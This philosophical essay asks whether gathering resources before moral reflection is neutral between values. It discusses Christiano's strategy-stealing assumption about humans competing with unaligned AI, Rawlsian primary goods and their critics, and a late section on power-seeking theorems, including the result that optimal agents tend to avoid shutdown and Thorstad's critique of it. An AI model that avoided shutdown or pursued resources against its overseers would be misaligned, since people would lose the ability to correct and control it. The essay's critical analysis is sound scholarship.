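# Objections that large-scale resource acquisition is itself a value choice

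## The plan to gather resources first, and the charge against it

The acquire-first strategy is a proposal for acting under moral uncertainty, when a person or society does not know which moral view is right. Its followers gather widely useful resources now (money, land, energy, computing power, political influence) and decide after reflection how to use them. Defenders consider the gathering neutral between moral views, since resources serve almost any goal a person might end up with. Critics reply that gathering on a large scale already means taking a moral side, because it transforms places, shuts other people out, and benefits the holders of some moral views far more than the holders of others.

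A hypothetical coalition of communities finds an unsettled river basin with timber, ore and a good site for a dam. Its members disagree about ethics and know that they may change their minds. Some think the best future has the most happy people. Others care mainly about preserving their villages' way of life, and a few suspect that people ought to leave the basin alone. A rival group may be on its way. The coalition could claim the basin and build mines and mills there before settling any of these questions, reasoning that the steel will be useful whichever view turns out to be right.

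### The symmetry argument

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an influential statement of this reasoning, considers how people might fare in competition with an unaligned AI, meaning one with goals that people do not share. If the AI controls 1% of the world's resources, people could split the other 99% among 99 groups with 1% each. If each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred parties should expect equal amounts. People would then keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future, however skilful the AI is.

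In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which predates the post, Jessica Taylor studied games in which each of n players picks an action and receives a share. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1. They depend on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world, X, that the players may not know. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares, whatever X is, if it knows the other players' policy. Christiano's 99% figure is the case where k = 100.

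The proof works as follows for 1,000 players, ten of whom are outside the coalition. The 990 insiders form 99 teams of ten, and each team independently draws its moves from the same probability distribution that the ten outsiders use. The outsiders are then in the same position as every team, so each of the hundred groups has an expected share of one hundredth of the total. The insiders need no opinion of their own about X, because they have copied whatever good judgement about X went into the outsiders' policy.

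The result holds only if the total is fixed, the same move yields the same amount whoever makes it, and the coalition knows its rivals' policy well enough to imitate it. Taylor treated this last requirement as a major problem, because in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on a group's position. A group upriver cannot simply repeat what a group on the coast does. It would have to copy how the coastal group turns its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor left open how anyone could do that. The guarantee also does not cover a coalition that its rivals outnumber. Taylor constructed a symmetric game in which the players who choose the most popular action divide everything between them. Any majority can pick an action at random, move together and take nearly the whole total, because outsiders can only guess which action it will be.

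Applying this reasoning to the real world requires a premise that Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption, after a term from game theory. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Christiano does not think the assumption is really true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to reason with. He lists eleven ways it could fail, including that people may care less about the distant future than a rival AI does.

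Lukas Finnveden's comment *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* sorts nine of the eleven failures under three headings. Some arise because the real contest isn't zero-sum. For example, a group can threaten to destroy value, or leave larger groups to fund public goods. Others arise because people want things besides influence, such as staying alive and sane. The third heading, which bears most directly on neutrality, is that influence is easier to gather in pursuit of some goals than others. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals whose achievement is easy to check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals. People whose goal is to "live well in the valley" therefore start at a disadvantage to people whose goal is to "produce more steel", whatever the ethical merits of each, because success is much harder to check.

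### Influence now, purposes later

The assumption depends heavily on influence being "flexible", which Christiano uses to mean that its holder can decide later what to use it for. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI with a settled goal can build exactly what that goal requires, but for people who are still undecided, keeping 99% of influence might be worth little if it came only in forms already committed to some purpose. In the discussion below his post, Christiano agreed that an AI acting for such people would look for a strategy that helps with a variety of long-term goals, getting them into a good position "and then ask the user later".

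The plan draws on the idea of convergent instrumental subgoals, which are intermediate aims, such as money or security, that help with many final aims. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano described these subgoals as "by definition shared by a broad range of values". But a broad range may not include every view, and people who share a use for something may not benefit from it equally.

Taylor's companion post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, raised the further complication that power has more than one dimension, and some kinds suit some values better than others. Her example is a sun that will turn either green or blue in ten years. People who expect green buy panels that absorb green light, and people who expect blue buy the other kind, so no single number measures how much power each person has. For someone undecided,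 Taylor proposed matching the market. If 60% of all panels bought absorb green, the undecided buyer puts 60% of the budget into green panels and 40% into blue, and generates the same percentage of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns. She extended the method to disagreements about which times matter and which parts of the universe are best to colonise.

Matching competitors' spending protects an undecided coalition from falling behind, but it is not fully neutral, because the coalition ends up investing in whatever its competitors have chosen. Suppose that some members may come to care most about an undammed river, and that nobody else is spending anything to keep rivers undammed. The matching rule then directs nothing towards that possibility.

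Even complete success at gathering resources doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome. Wei Dai, who pressed Christiano at length in the same discussion, observed that people were using one name for two assumptions. The narrow assumption is that people can capture as much flexible influence as a comparable AI. The stronger one adds that, given the universe and human values as they are, capturing that influence leads to an acceptable outcome. The arithmetic of the 99 groups supports only the narrow assumption. People could win their share and then waste it, and Christiano himself worried about people handing their resources to some unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time". The coalition could likewise secure the basin and then reason badly about what to do with it.

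Reflection is meant to close that gap, and its most ambitious form is the long reflection, an extended period of moral inquiry before irreversible decisions about the long-term future. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements of the idea. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, described a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before making decisions such as whether to spread to the stars. The philosopher William MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating the matter for 10,000 years, once the risk of extinction had fallen to almost zero. In another interview he allowed a million years, and argued that even this is very little compared with the time civilisation may have ahead of it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in *What is existential security?*,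 places the Long Reflection after humanity reaches lasting safety from existential risk and before it goes on to achieve its potential.

A person can favour either the long reflection or the acquire-first strategy without favouring the other. In MacAskill's account, people do little about moving to the stars during those millennia, so the largest acquisition comes only after the reflection ends. Some acquisition still comes earlier, since he also supposes that by then people have far greater technological power than they have now, and they would need resources to build it. His more recent essay, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), makes this explicit. It treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. Adapting John Rawls's idea of primary goods, MacAskill suggests that some things benefit a society whatever futures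 its people are aiming towards, and material abundance is first on his provisional list.

How open the future looks depends partly on who describes it. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay that takes up Ord's proposal, describes the cosmos as "a mostly barren void" that people could transform into a "bliss-filled utopia". Someone who values the void as it is would be unlikely to accept this as a neutral account of the options.

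Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, raised a different doubt, about the advice usually given to people whose moral priority is preventing very bad outcomes. The advice is to keep humanity going and let wiser descendants choose. But Gloor argued that if careful and compassionate people do end up in charge, most of the bad futures have already been averted. The danger is that things go wrong before anyone reflects, and waiting does little to prevent that. Gloor was criticizing the case for reducing extinction risk, but his point also applies to resources. A larger stock helps people with this outlook only if careful and compassionate people end up controlling it, and it can make the bad outcomes bigger if others do.

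### Three claims in the word "neutral"

It helps to divide the claim of neutrality into three, though none of these writers does so in these terms.

- Usefulness: on every moral view, people have a use for more resources.
- Permissibility: on every moral view, people may acquire them.
- Balance: acquiring them leaves the prospects of the different moral views, relative to one another, as they were. A view's prospects are how far the future is likely to go as its holders think it should.

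Mining the basin could be useful to every member of the coalition and still be wrong, or still favor some members' values over others. Suppose that herders graze the basin in summer. A member who would gladly spend the proceeds of the mine on clinics may still believe that nobody has the right to drive the herders out. Now suppose that there are no herders and everyone agrees that mining is allowed. The members who care about village life need one mill and have little use for a hundred more, while those who want as many happy people as possible can use every ton of steel. Everyone gains and no one does wrong, but the second group gains more, which shifts the balance between the two outlooks in its favor.

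The argument for convergent subgoals is that acquiring resources is useful for a broad range of values. Taylor's theorem doesn't address whether acquiring them is permissible, because in her games every player may take every action and no action is wrong in itself. It does address the balance of influence, but only between the coalition and the outsiders. Christiano's example counts 99 groups as one side because they are human, though they could disagree about every moral question. Even a flawless proof that people keep 99% of the influence would not settle whose values gain an advantage within that 99%. Christiano did not claim otherwise. He wrote that he had imagined the assumption as something to grant for the sake of argument, such as when arguing that some method of aligning AI would turn out acceptably. Anyone who cites the assumption to show that acquiring resources is morally neutral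 has added their own claims about usefulness, permissibility and balance.

Defenders have a good reply, that holding back also shifts the balance between views. If the coalition stays out and the rival never arrives, the basin remains wild, as some members wanted. If the rival does arrive, those members gain nothing from staying out, and everyone else loses the ore. Whether acquisition favours a view therefore depends on what would happen without it. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who treats abstaining as the neutral choice. But defenders who use it also concede that acquiring is not neutral, and must argue that it is the better of the two options.

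### Claiming and converting

"Acquiring" a resource can mean claiming it (gaining control of it) or converting it (physically transforming it or using it up), and the two have very different consequences. The coalition could post guards at the passes, agree a border with its rival and touch nothing. It could still mine the basin, farm it, give it away or leave it alone later. If it dams the river and fells the old forest, it loses some of those choices, and replanting will not restore them in time for the people who turn out to have wanted them. MacAskill compares a society that does not know its destination to travellers lost in the wilderness who make for higher ground to survey the terrain. The comparison fits claiming better than converting, because the climb leaves the terrain much as it was.

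Wei Dai raised the problem of conversion in his exchange with Christiano. An unaligned AI might use up resources that are valuable for human goals to get resources that are valuable for its own. If an aligned AI copies this strategy, then by the time people work out what their goals are, the things they needed no longer exist. Dai immediately withdrew the objection, because Christiano had proposed strategy-stealing as an interim measure that people would replace before they had access to most of the universe's resources, say within a thousand years. That answer is strong for the universe as a whole, most of which would still be untouched, but much weaker for a single river basin or for the Earth, which people could transform completely in that time.

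So the most defensible form of the acquire-first strategy is to claim widely and convert little until the reflection is done. This still leaves two difficulties. First, claiming land shuts others out even if no one mines it. The herders lose their summer grazing whether the coalition posts a guard at the pass or builds a dam. Second, the coalition faces competition. It has to pay its guards, and a rival that smelts its ore this year has more to spend on the next basin. The symmetry argument protects the coalition's share only if its members acquire as effectively as the rival does. If the rival's best method is to turn ore into machines that dig more ore, copying that method uses up the basin too. A coalition that claims without converting can no longer count on the theorem to preserve its share.

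## Does every moral outlook want more resources?

The claim that people have a use for more resources whatever their moral view resembles an older one in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls based his account of social justice on "primary goods", which he presumed any rational person would want, whatever else they wanted. Within two years, critics objected that some rational people would not want more of these goods, and much of their criticism also applies to a coalition deciding whether to mine a river basin.

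### Why Rawls needed goods that everyone wants

Rawls was looking for fair principles to divide what people produce by cooperating. His argument, as the philosopher János Kis reconstructed it in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2002), runs roughly as follows.

1. If people bargain over the principles as they are, the result reflects who happens to be rich or talented. "To each according to his threat advantage" is not a principle of justice.
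2. So imagine people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them their class, their talents and their conception of the good, meaning their idea of what makes a life worth living.
3. People who don't know what they want have nothing to aim at, and so cannot choose rationally.
4. Some goods, however, help with any plan of life. Rawls's list covers basic rights and freedoms, the powers and opportunities open to a person, income, wealth, and whatever in society supports people's self-respect.
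5. It is always rational to want more of these goods rather than less, so the choosers can aim to get as much of them as possible.
6. Being extremely cautious, they secure equal liberty and fair opportunity first. They then allow inequalities of income only where these improve the position of the worst-off.

The acquire-first strategy uses much the same reasoning. The coalition's members don't know what they will want after reflection, so even without a veil, they too seek things that serve almost any goal.

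Kis points out that people choosing behind Rawls's veil can safely assume they prefer more to less only if nobody in ordinary life has a conflicting preference that outweighs this one. If some people do, the choosers cannot tell whether they are among them, so they no longer know what to aim at. They also cannot weigh the odds, because Rawls gave them no probabilities. The coalition's members can estimate probabilities, and if they think it 95% likely that they will want the steel, digging for ore may be a sensible bet. But it is a bet on which moral views will turn out to be right, so it is not neutral between them.

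Rawls claimed less for primary goods than this dispute might suggest. In the revised edition of his book, Rawls (1999) described them as a common public measure, based on an agreement to compare people's situations only by things they all normally need to carry out their plans. The measure does not include the satisfaction people get from the goods or rank one plan of life above another. Even if everyone can use the goods, a given sum may advance some plans further than others.

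### Plans that more wealth does not help

Thomas Nagel's *Rawls on Justice* (1973) found an individualistic bias in the idea of primary goods. Money and personal liberty are more useful to someone pursuing her own plan than to someone who thinks a good life depends on how the people around her live. Adrian Piper, in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, summarises Nagel's worry: people behind the veil may commit themselves to social arrangements that turn out, once the veil lifts, to violate their deepest convictions. Some of the coalition's members are in this position because they care about village life, which requires neighbours who come to the festivals and help mend the shared nets. Doubling every household's income would not provide such neighbours, and may enable the existing ones to move to town.

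Adina Schwartz's *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973) uses the example of a socialist. Behind the veil of ignorance, she has to assume, like everyone else, that she prefers more wealth to less. By Piper's account, Schwartz argued that this assumption would contribute to a society based on the same preference, and that the socialist would find that society unacceptable once she discovered she was a socialist. Earning less would not help her, because she objects to the society she has to live in.

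Kis illustrated the point by comparing two social orders that both respect basic rights. One relies on private property, markets between strangers and associations that people join for a purpose. In the other, people have overlapping claims on the same land, owe open-ended duties to particular relatives and neighbours, and belong to communities they were born into. Rawls's list favours the market order, because incomes are more likely to grow there and because Rawls thought that people get their self-respect partly from associations they have freely joined. Someone who thinks that self-respect properly comes from belonging and tradition would describe its social bases differently. A survey of how people feel could not settle this disagreement, because it is about which sources of self-respect are right.

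In *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, a chapter published by Econlib, the economist Anthony de Jasay supposed that a life plan is like climbing Piz Palü, a mountain in the Alps, and that primary goods are like boots. The climber either reaches the top or doesn't, and nobody needs two pairs of boots to climb one mountain. If so, a person with enough primary goods to carry out their plan has no reason to want more.

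De Jasay offered this as one side of a dilemma. If people stop caring about having more once they have enough, Rawls's choosers have a single target figure and nothing to maximise. If people go on caring, they want primary goods partly for enjoyment and not only as tools. De Jasay thought Rawls's theory needed the second reading, in which people are never indifferent to having more, although their need is less intense above a satisfactory level. He also noted that Rawls described a life plan as a mosaic of smaller plans, which a person can complete one at a time.

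Neither reading supports the claim that acquisition is neutral. If resources are only tools, people who have completed their plans have no use for more. If people want resources because they enjoy them, the wish for more is a taste that an ascetic may not share.

### Keeping something in reserve

In a 1975 article that Kis discusses, Allen Buchanan defended primary goods by arguing that conceptions of the good are no less fallible than scientific theories, so a rational person stays ready to revise hers. She will therefore want whatever helps her revise it well, such as freedom of speech. She will also want assets that are as flexible as possible, such as wealth, so that she can act on a new conception. Christiano made nearly the same case for flexible influence 44 years later.

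Kis answered with the example of an ascetic who, because of the enormous misery in the world, works very hard and gives away everything he does not need for bare subsistence. The ascetic admits that in old age he might convert to hedonism, for reasons he cannot now foresee. By Buchanan's argument, he should save in case that happens. But whatever he saves, he withholds from people in misery today, which violates his present convictions. Kis concludes that saving would mean siding against the outlook the ascetic now holds, so it would not be a prudent way of staying neutral between the two.

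Kis makes the ascetic's choice too stark when he says the ascetic must either hold to his convictions and save nothing, or admit that they are too weak and give them up. Someone who is 90% sure that he should give everything away might reasonably keep a little back. The example still shows that keeping a reserve involves a sacrifice, mainly for people whose moral concerns are urgent. A coalition member who would spend this year's ore money on people who are sick now loses something with every year of reflection, while one who cares about how many people are alive in ten thousand years loses very little. The ascetic accepts acquisition, since he wants to earn as much as he can, but he objects to keeping what he earns.

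Other people want their influence to be less flexible. Kis recalls Derek Parfit's example of a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He expects that by then he will have become a conservative and will want to keep it, so he signs a document giving the land away that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. A coalition member who fears what wealth will do to the coalition is in a similar position, and for her the dangerous part of the plan is the promise to decide later.

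Even people who are content to wait have to hold their resources in a particular form. Bruce Ackerman, another political philosopher, imagined a substance called manna, which people could divide without limit and turn into any physical object. Manna would, by definition, suit every conception of the good. Kis objects that real people hold bundles of different goods, which they can neither divide nor transform at will. The same difficulty arose with Taylor's solar panels.

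### Neutral in aim but not in effect

Rawls replied to his critics in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) that a well-ordered society gives different ways of life fair conditions in which to establish themselves. He argued that if a way of life cannot last and win followers even under equal freedom and mutual toleration, people should ask whether it was viable and whether they should regret its passing.

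In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, Will Kymlicka (1989) later argued that the charge of individualism rests on misreadings of liberal theory. In a passage that Kis quotes, he granted that a way of life costs more when other people's aims do not fit with it, but denied that this is bias, because those people have looked at the options and judged freely. Socialists who cannot convince them will find it hard to get the resources for a socialist community.

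Kis doubts that people ever face that choice. In one of his scenarios, villagers with a surplus give it to those who are short, and expect the same help when they run short themselves. One year some of them sell part of their surplus instead, each supposing that few others will, but many do. Villagers who run short now have to borrow on the market, and repaying the loans leaves them with nothing to give in later years. The network of gifts collapses, although nobody chose to end it or used force. Kis rejects the case for restricting ownership to protect such networks, but he argues that the market's success does not show that people weighed the two ways of life and preferred the market.

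Rawls (1988) clarified his position in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* by distinguishing neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. He was answering the suspicion that his view was arbitrarily biased in favour of individualism. Institutions are neutral in aim if nobody designs them to favour one conception of the good over another. They are neutral in effect if they don't change which conceptions people adopt or which ones last. Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory but gave up neutrality of effect as impossible, because any lasting set of institutions influences which ways of life survive.

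The acquire-first strategy can be neutral in aim. The coalition may mine the basin without wishing to favor the members who want a populous future over those who want village life. But someone who is unsure about ethics cares about the strategy's effects. She wants to know that whichever moral view turns out to be right, its prospects will not have suffered while she was deciding, and a neutral aim does not guarantee that.

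Rawls could give up neutrality of effect because his theory still offered institutions that treat people as free and equal. He also narrowed his claim about primary goods. According to the foreword of a later reprint of Rawls's first edition, many changes in the revised edition responded to criticism, and some concerned the nature and justification of these goods. In his later work, they are goods justified by the political ideas that citizens of a constitutional democracy share, and he addressed the theory to those citizens. Kis thinks this gives up too much, because the theory can then no longer judge between democracy and its rivals. Defenders of the acquire-first strategy would lose even more by narrowing their claim in the same way. They want resources to serve whatever view people reach after a long reflection, and that view may be one that no present-day citizen holds.

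### Declining the surplus

Rawls had foreseen that some people would want less. In *A Theory of Justice* he allowed that some, for religious or other reasons, might turn out not to want more of the primary goods, and he replied that nobody would compel them to accept more. Economists call the assumption behind this reply free disposal, meaning that people can get rid of whatever they do not want at no cost. Someone with ten sacks of grain can then do anything that she could have done with six, by throwing four away. If A is the set of options that come with the smaller stock and B the set that come with the larger, B contains everything in A, and so

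max over B of v(x) ≥ max over A of v(x)

for every way v of valuing the options. The inequality holds however eccentric v is, which makes free disposal very attractive to anyone defending the neutrality of resources. It does require that the larger stock really brings all the old options with it.

Having resources sometimes removes an option. A village with no medicine does no wrong when it sends none to a sick neighbour. Once it has a full dispensary, it must either share the medicine or refuse to, so it can no longer be innocently unable to help. Wealth may also change the people who hold it. Rawls himself remarked, elsewhere in the same book, that beyond some point wealth is more likely to hinder people than to help them.

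Refusing resources also has drawbacks. If a member of the coalition gives up her share of the steel, other members will use it, perhaps for purposes she opposes. Schwartz's socialist can live on a small income, but she cannot by herself stop others in her society from wanting larger ones. A villager in Kis's scenario can refuse to sell her grain and still lose the neighbours who would have fed her in a bad year.

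Free disposal also doesn't answer people who object to how the surplus came about. A member who thinks the river should run freely may refuse her share of the electricity, but the dam is still there. The argument assumes that the world is otherwise the same whether a person has more or less, but large-scale acquisition changes the world. The argument works better for claiming resources than for converting them, since a coalition that has only posted guards can still withdraw them. Even then, it doesn't answer people who think that leaving a thing untaken is part of acting well.

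### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some AI researchers have tried to prove that many different goals would lead an agent to seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad describes and criticises two of the best-known attempts. The more sophisticated one, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states, one step at a time. A reward function represents the agent's values by assigning a number to each state. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

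Turner and colleagues measured the power that a state s gives the agent by how well the agent can expect to do from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward from following the best plan that starts at s. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward the agent gets for already being in s. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

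They then proved that a state with more options gives at least as much power as a state with fewer, on "most" reward functions. One state has more options than another, in their sense, if the futures open from it include a copy of all the futures open from the other, with the states relabelled. "Most" means that if we start from any beliefs about the rewards and reassign the rewards to the states in every possible way, at least as many of these arrangements favour the state with more options as favour the other. A further theorem covers two acts that lead into separate parts of the environment, which the agent can reach in no other way. If one part contains a copy of the other, moving into the larger part is optimal at least as often as moving into the smaller, in the same sense of "most".

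Suppose, for example, that the coalition must either sign the basin away for good, or keep it and then dam it, farm it or leave it wild. These four outcomes can be ranked from best to worst in 24 ways. Each outcome comes top in six rankings, so keeping the basin leads to the best outcome in 18 of the 24. Models of this kind often represent an agent's shutdown as a single state it cannot leave. Turner and colleagues used similar reasoning to conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

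Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics, but he points out that the theorems concern keeping options open, and that Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. He also distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that something would help agents achieve their goals, and that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In the case of the basin, too, usefulness does not establish permissibility.

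Counting arrangements is also a poor guide to anyone's values. Thorstad imagines an agent who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values among these four acts rank some other act above helping, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to do anything but help. Moral views are not random shuffles of one another, and someone who is unsure about ethics does not give every possible ranking equal weight.

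The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. In Thorstad's Dreamland example, a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. Once the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal on most reward functions. Either a sensible agent sees that these states are much alike, in which case counting them separately was a mistake, or designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. The same problem can arise in the basin example above, which treats "leave it wild" as a single outcome. A pilgrim might list a dozen ways of living lightly beside an undammed river and only one way of having ruined it, and the theorem then favours leaving the dam unbuilt.

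Dmitri Gallow's results, as Thorstad reports them, limit the conclusion further. If one assumes little about what an agent's designers will do, one can expect the agent to have only general leanings towards preserving options, keeping its present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. He adds that a leaning towards preserving options is not a leaning towards making them as secure as possible. For the coalition, preserving options is as much a reason not to dam the basin as it is to keep a rival from wrecking it.

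A model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which Thorstad also examines, deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent adds up the value it finds in each. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that always returns the resources invested and sometimes yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there, and that its best plans all draw resources from the region if the proceeds would increase the value it gets elsewhere. If the agent does care about the region, but the region's best and worst states differ in value by only c, its best plans still draw resources from the region whenever a cheap lunch there would add more than c in value elsewhere.

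In the toy version, the agent values ordered bits of information, and it can destroy one bit to get the energy to restore another. If it values a bit at 2 in one region and at 5 in another, it gains 3 each time it destroys a bit in the first region to restore one in the second. It has a reason to continue until there are no more bits to destroy in the first region or to restore in the second.

Thorstad observes that moral philosophers have long argued about trade-offs like these and have several ways of resisting them, including side constraints, risk aversion and limits on how much value an agent can gain. An agent that adds up value across regions and accepts no constraints already has an aggregative view. So the proof closest to the claim that everyone wants more resources assumes one of the moral outlooks in dispute.

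Thorstad criticises the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is far stronger than the claim that resources are useful. The weaker claim remains a plausible generalisation despite his criticisms, but the theorems do not show that it holds for every moral view.

### From fair shares to a river basin

Rawls was asking how to divide what a society produces when its members already have equal liberties. He says some people may have more if they acquire it in ways that improve the situation of those who have less. A coalition entering the basin doesn't have to meet any such condition unless it adopts one, and the herders were never parties to its plans.

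The difference in setting weakens part of Nagel's objection. He worried about goods that suit separate individuals, but the coalition could own the basin in common and spend the proceeds on festivals and shared nets. His more general point still applies, because some people can live well only in a certain kind of society, and a mining boom may destroy that society before reflection is over.

On either scale, nearly everyone has a use for some resources. The ascetic needs an income to give away, and people who want to protect the river need boats and wages for wardens. Far fewer people want more without limit. That desire comes naturally to people who think each additional unit can do more good, but it makes little sense for someone whose plan is complete.

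Rawls also dealt with people who fare badly under his measure by assuming that the members of a society are rational persons "able to adjust their conceptions of the good to their situation". It is reasonable to ask this of someone with expensive tastes, who can learn to enjoy cheaper wine, but strange to ask it of a member who believes that driving the herders out is wrong, since she could adjust only by giving up that belief. The coalition proposed to gather resources first so that it could find out later whether beliefs like hers are true.

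## How much each moral view gains from more resources

Coalition members who agree that steel is useful may still disagree about how much is worth having. Another objection to the acquire-first strategy is therefore that the case for gathering vast resources depends on an aggregative view, one that ranks outcomes by adding up value across individuals, places and times.

### Six value functions

Let R be the resources the coalition controls, with R = 1 today, and suppose R rises to 1,000. The simple functions below illustrate six kinds of moral view.

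| View | Value of R | At R = 1 | At R = 1,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R | 1 | 1,000 | +999 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + ln R | 1 | 7.91 | +6.91 |
| Bounded | R/(R + 1) | 0.5 | 0.999 | +0.499 |
| Threshold | 1 if R ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person-affecting | 1 + 0.5 ln R | 1 | 4.45 | +3.45 |
| Priority to preventing suffering | R − (100 × 0.02R) | −1 | −1,000 | −999 |

On the linear view, each further unit of resources adds as much value as the last. This suits someone who wants as many happy people as possible and expects each unit to support the same number of additional people. On the logarithmic view, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. On the bounded view, value approaches a ceiling of 1 as resources grow. On the threshold view, value depends only on whether the coalition has enough, which it already does here.

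The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now. The table assumes that each person's benefit grows logarithmically with resources, and that each has a 50% chance of living to enjoy the new wealth. The last row assumes that each unit of resources produces one unit of happiness and 0.02 units of suffering, and that a unit of suffering counts 100 times as much as a unit of happiness.

The gains in different rows are not in a common unit, so the table does not show that the linear view has 2,000 times as much at stake as the bounded one. A gain of 0.499 is almost everything the bounded view could still gain. Comparisons within a row are safer. The first tenfold increase, from 1 to 10, accounts for 82% of the bounded view's total gain and a third of the logarithmic view's, but less than 1% of the linear view's. The charge is therefore correct that someone with a bounded view has good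 reason to support a modest mine and very little reason to support a hundred more.

The last row would be positive, at +799, if suffering counted ten times as much as happiness instead of a hundred. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates his own weight at roughly four to ten times, after allowing for moral uncertainty. With a weight of ten, growth is good as long as it creates less than one unit of suffering for every ten of happiness. The result then depends heavily on whose suffering counts, since expansion might also spread suffering among nonhuman beings. It also depends on how people use the resources. A coalition that spent its new wealth relieving existing suffering could satisfy even someone who cares only about reducing suffering.

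### Bostrom's astronomical waste

The best-known calculation in favour of expansion is in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people. Each century of delay in settling it therefore forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that people will ever run on computers, he also made an estimate with ten billion biological humans per star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second of delay.

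Calling this "waste" assumes that unused starlight is a loss. Bostrom acknowledged that the argument also needs a way of measuring value that is aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are also happy, and that does not discount the future. He thought people who aren't utilitarians could accept this too, since someone who values friendship, noble character and beauty can reach the same conclusion by adding those up.

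He also argued that a view need only be partly aggregative to gain greatly from more resources. Suppose a coalition member's values are almost entirely logarithmic but include a small linear part, so that value is ln R + 0.01R. When R rises from 1 to 1,000, the logarithmic part adds 6.9 and the linear part adds 10. When R rises from 1 to a million, they add 13.8 and 10,000. At a large enough scale, the linear part accounts for nearly all of the gain, however small its coefficient. This extends the appeal of expansion well beyond strict utilitarians, but the extra support still comes from the aggregative part of people's values, so a member whose values have no such part has no reason to be persuaded.

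Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up only a small fraction of the time available. If the settled future would last a billion years, starting ten million years late loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the risk that it never happens. He therefore thought that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years.

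People with a linear view, on which value grows in proportion to resources, lose little from a long reflection. Ten thousand years of debate would use up one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, so the debate is worth having if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than 0.001 percentage points. Because the starlight lost by waiting matters so little, their main reason to gather resources early must be that it makes the future safer, for example by keeping a rival from taking everything.

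According to the EA Forum reference page *Astronomical waste*, later authors typically use Bostrom's phrase in a different sense, to mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion. Carl Shulman, for example, applied it to an asteroid that wipes out humanity. The change matters for neutrality because people with different moral views will disagree about which expansions are flawed.

### When only existing people count

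Bostrom separately considered a version of utilitarianism on which people's obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, leaving the supercluster empty harms no one. Sudden extinction would be bad because it would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He judged that to be roughly as bad as poverty, hunger and disease, so someone with this view has no overriding reason to care about space.

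Bostrom then argued that this might be too hasty. Advances in medicine or computing might allow some people alive today to live long enough to share in resources from space, and he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. How much they would gain is unclear. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, which suggests that personal benefits level off quickly. But future technology might turn resources into greatly expanded minds and billions of years of life, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why those benefits must level off.

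With a 1% chance of living to benefit, the person-affecting gain in the table falls from 3.45 to 0.07. If personal benefits also grow in proportion to resources, the gain at that 1% chance is about 10 (1% of 999). A person-affecting view therefore favours vast acquisition only under a bold assumption about what wealth can do for an individual. Even then, its holders want something different from the plan, because they need technology to arrive before they die. Bostrom concluded that they must therefore weigh speed against safety, while total utilitarians should always choose safety. If reflection lasted ten thousand years, existing people could lose everything they stood to gain.

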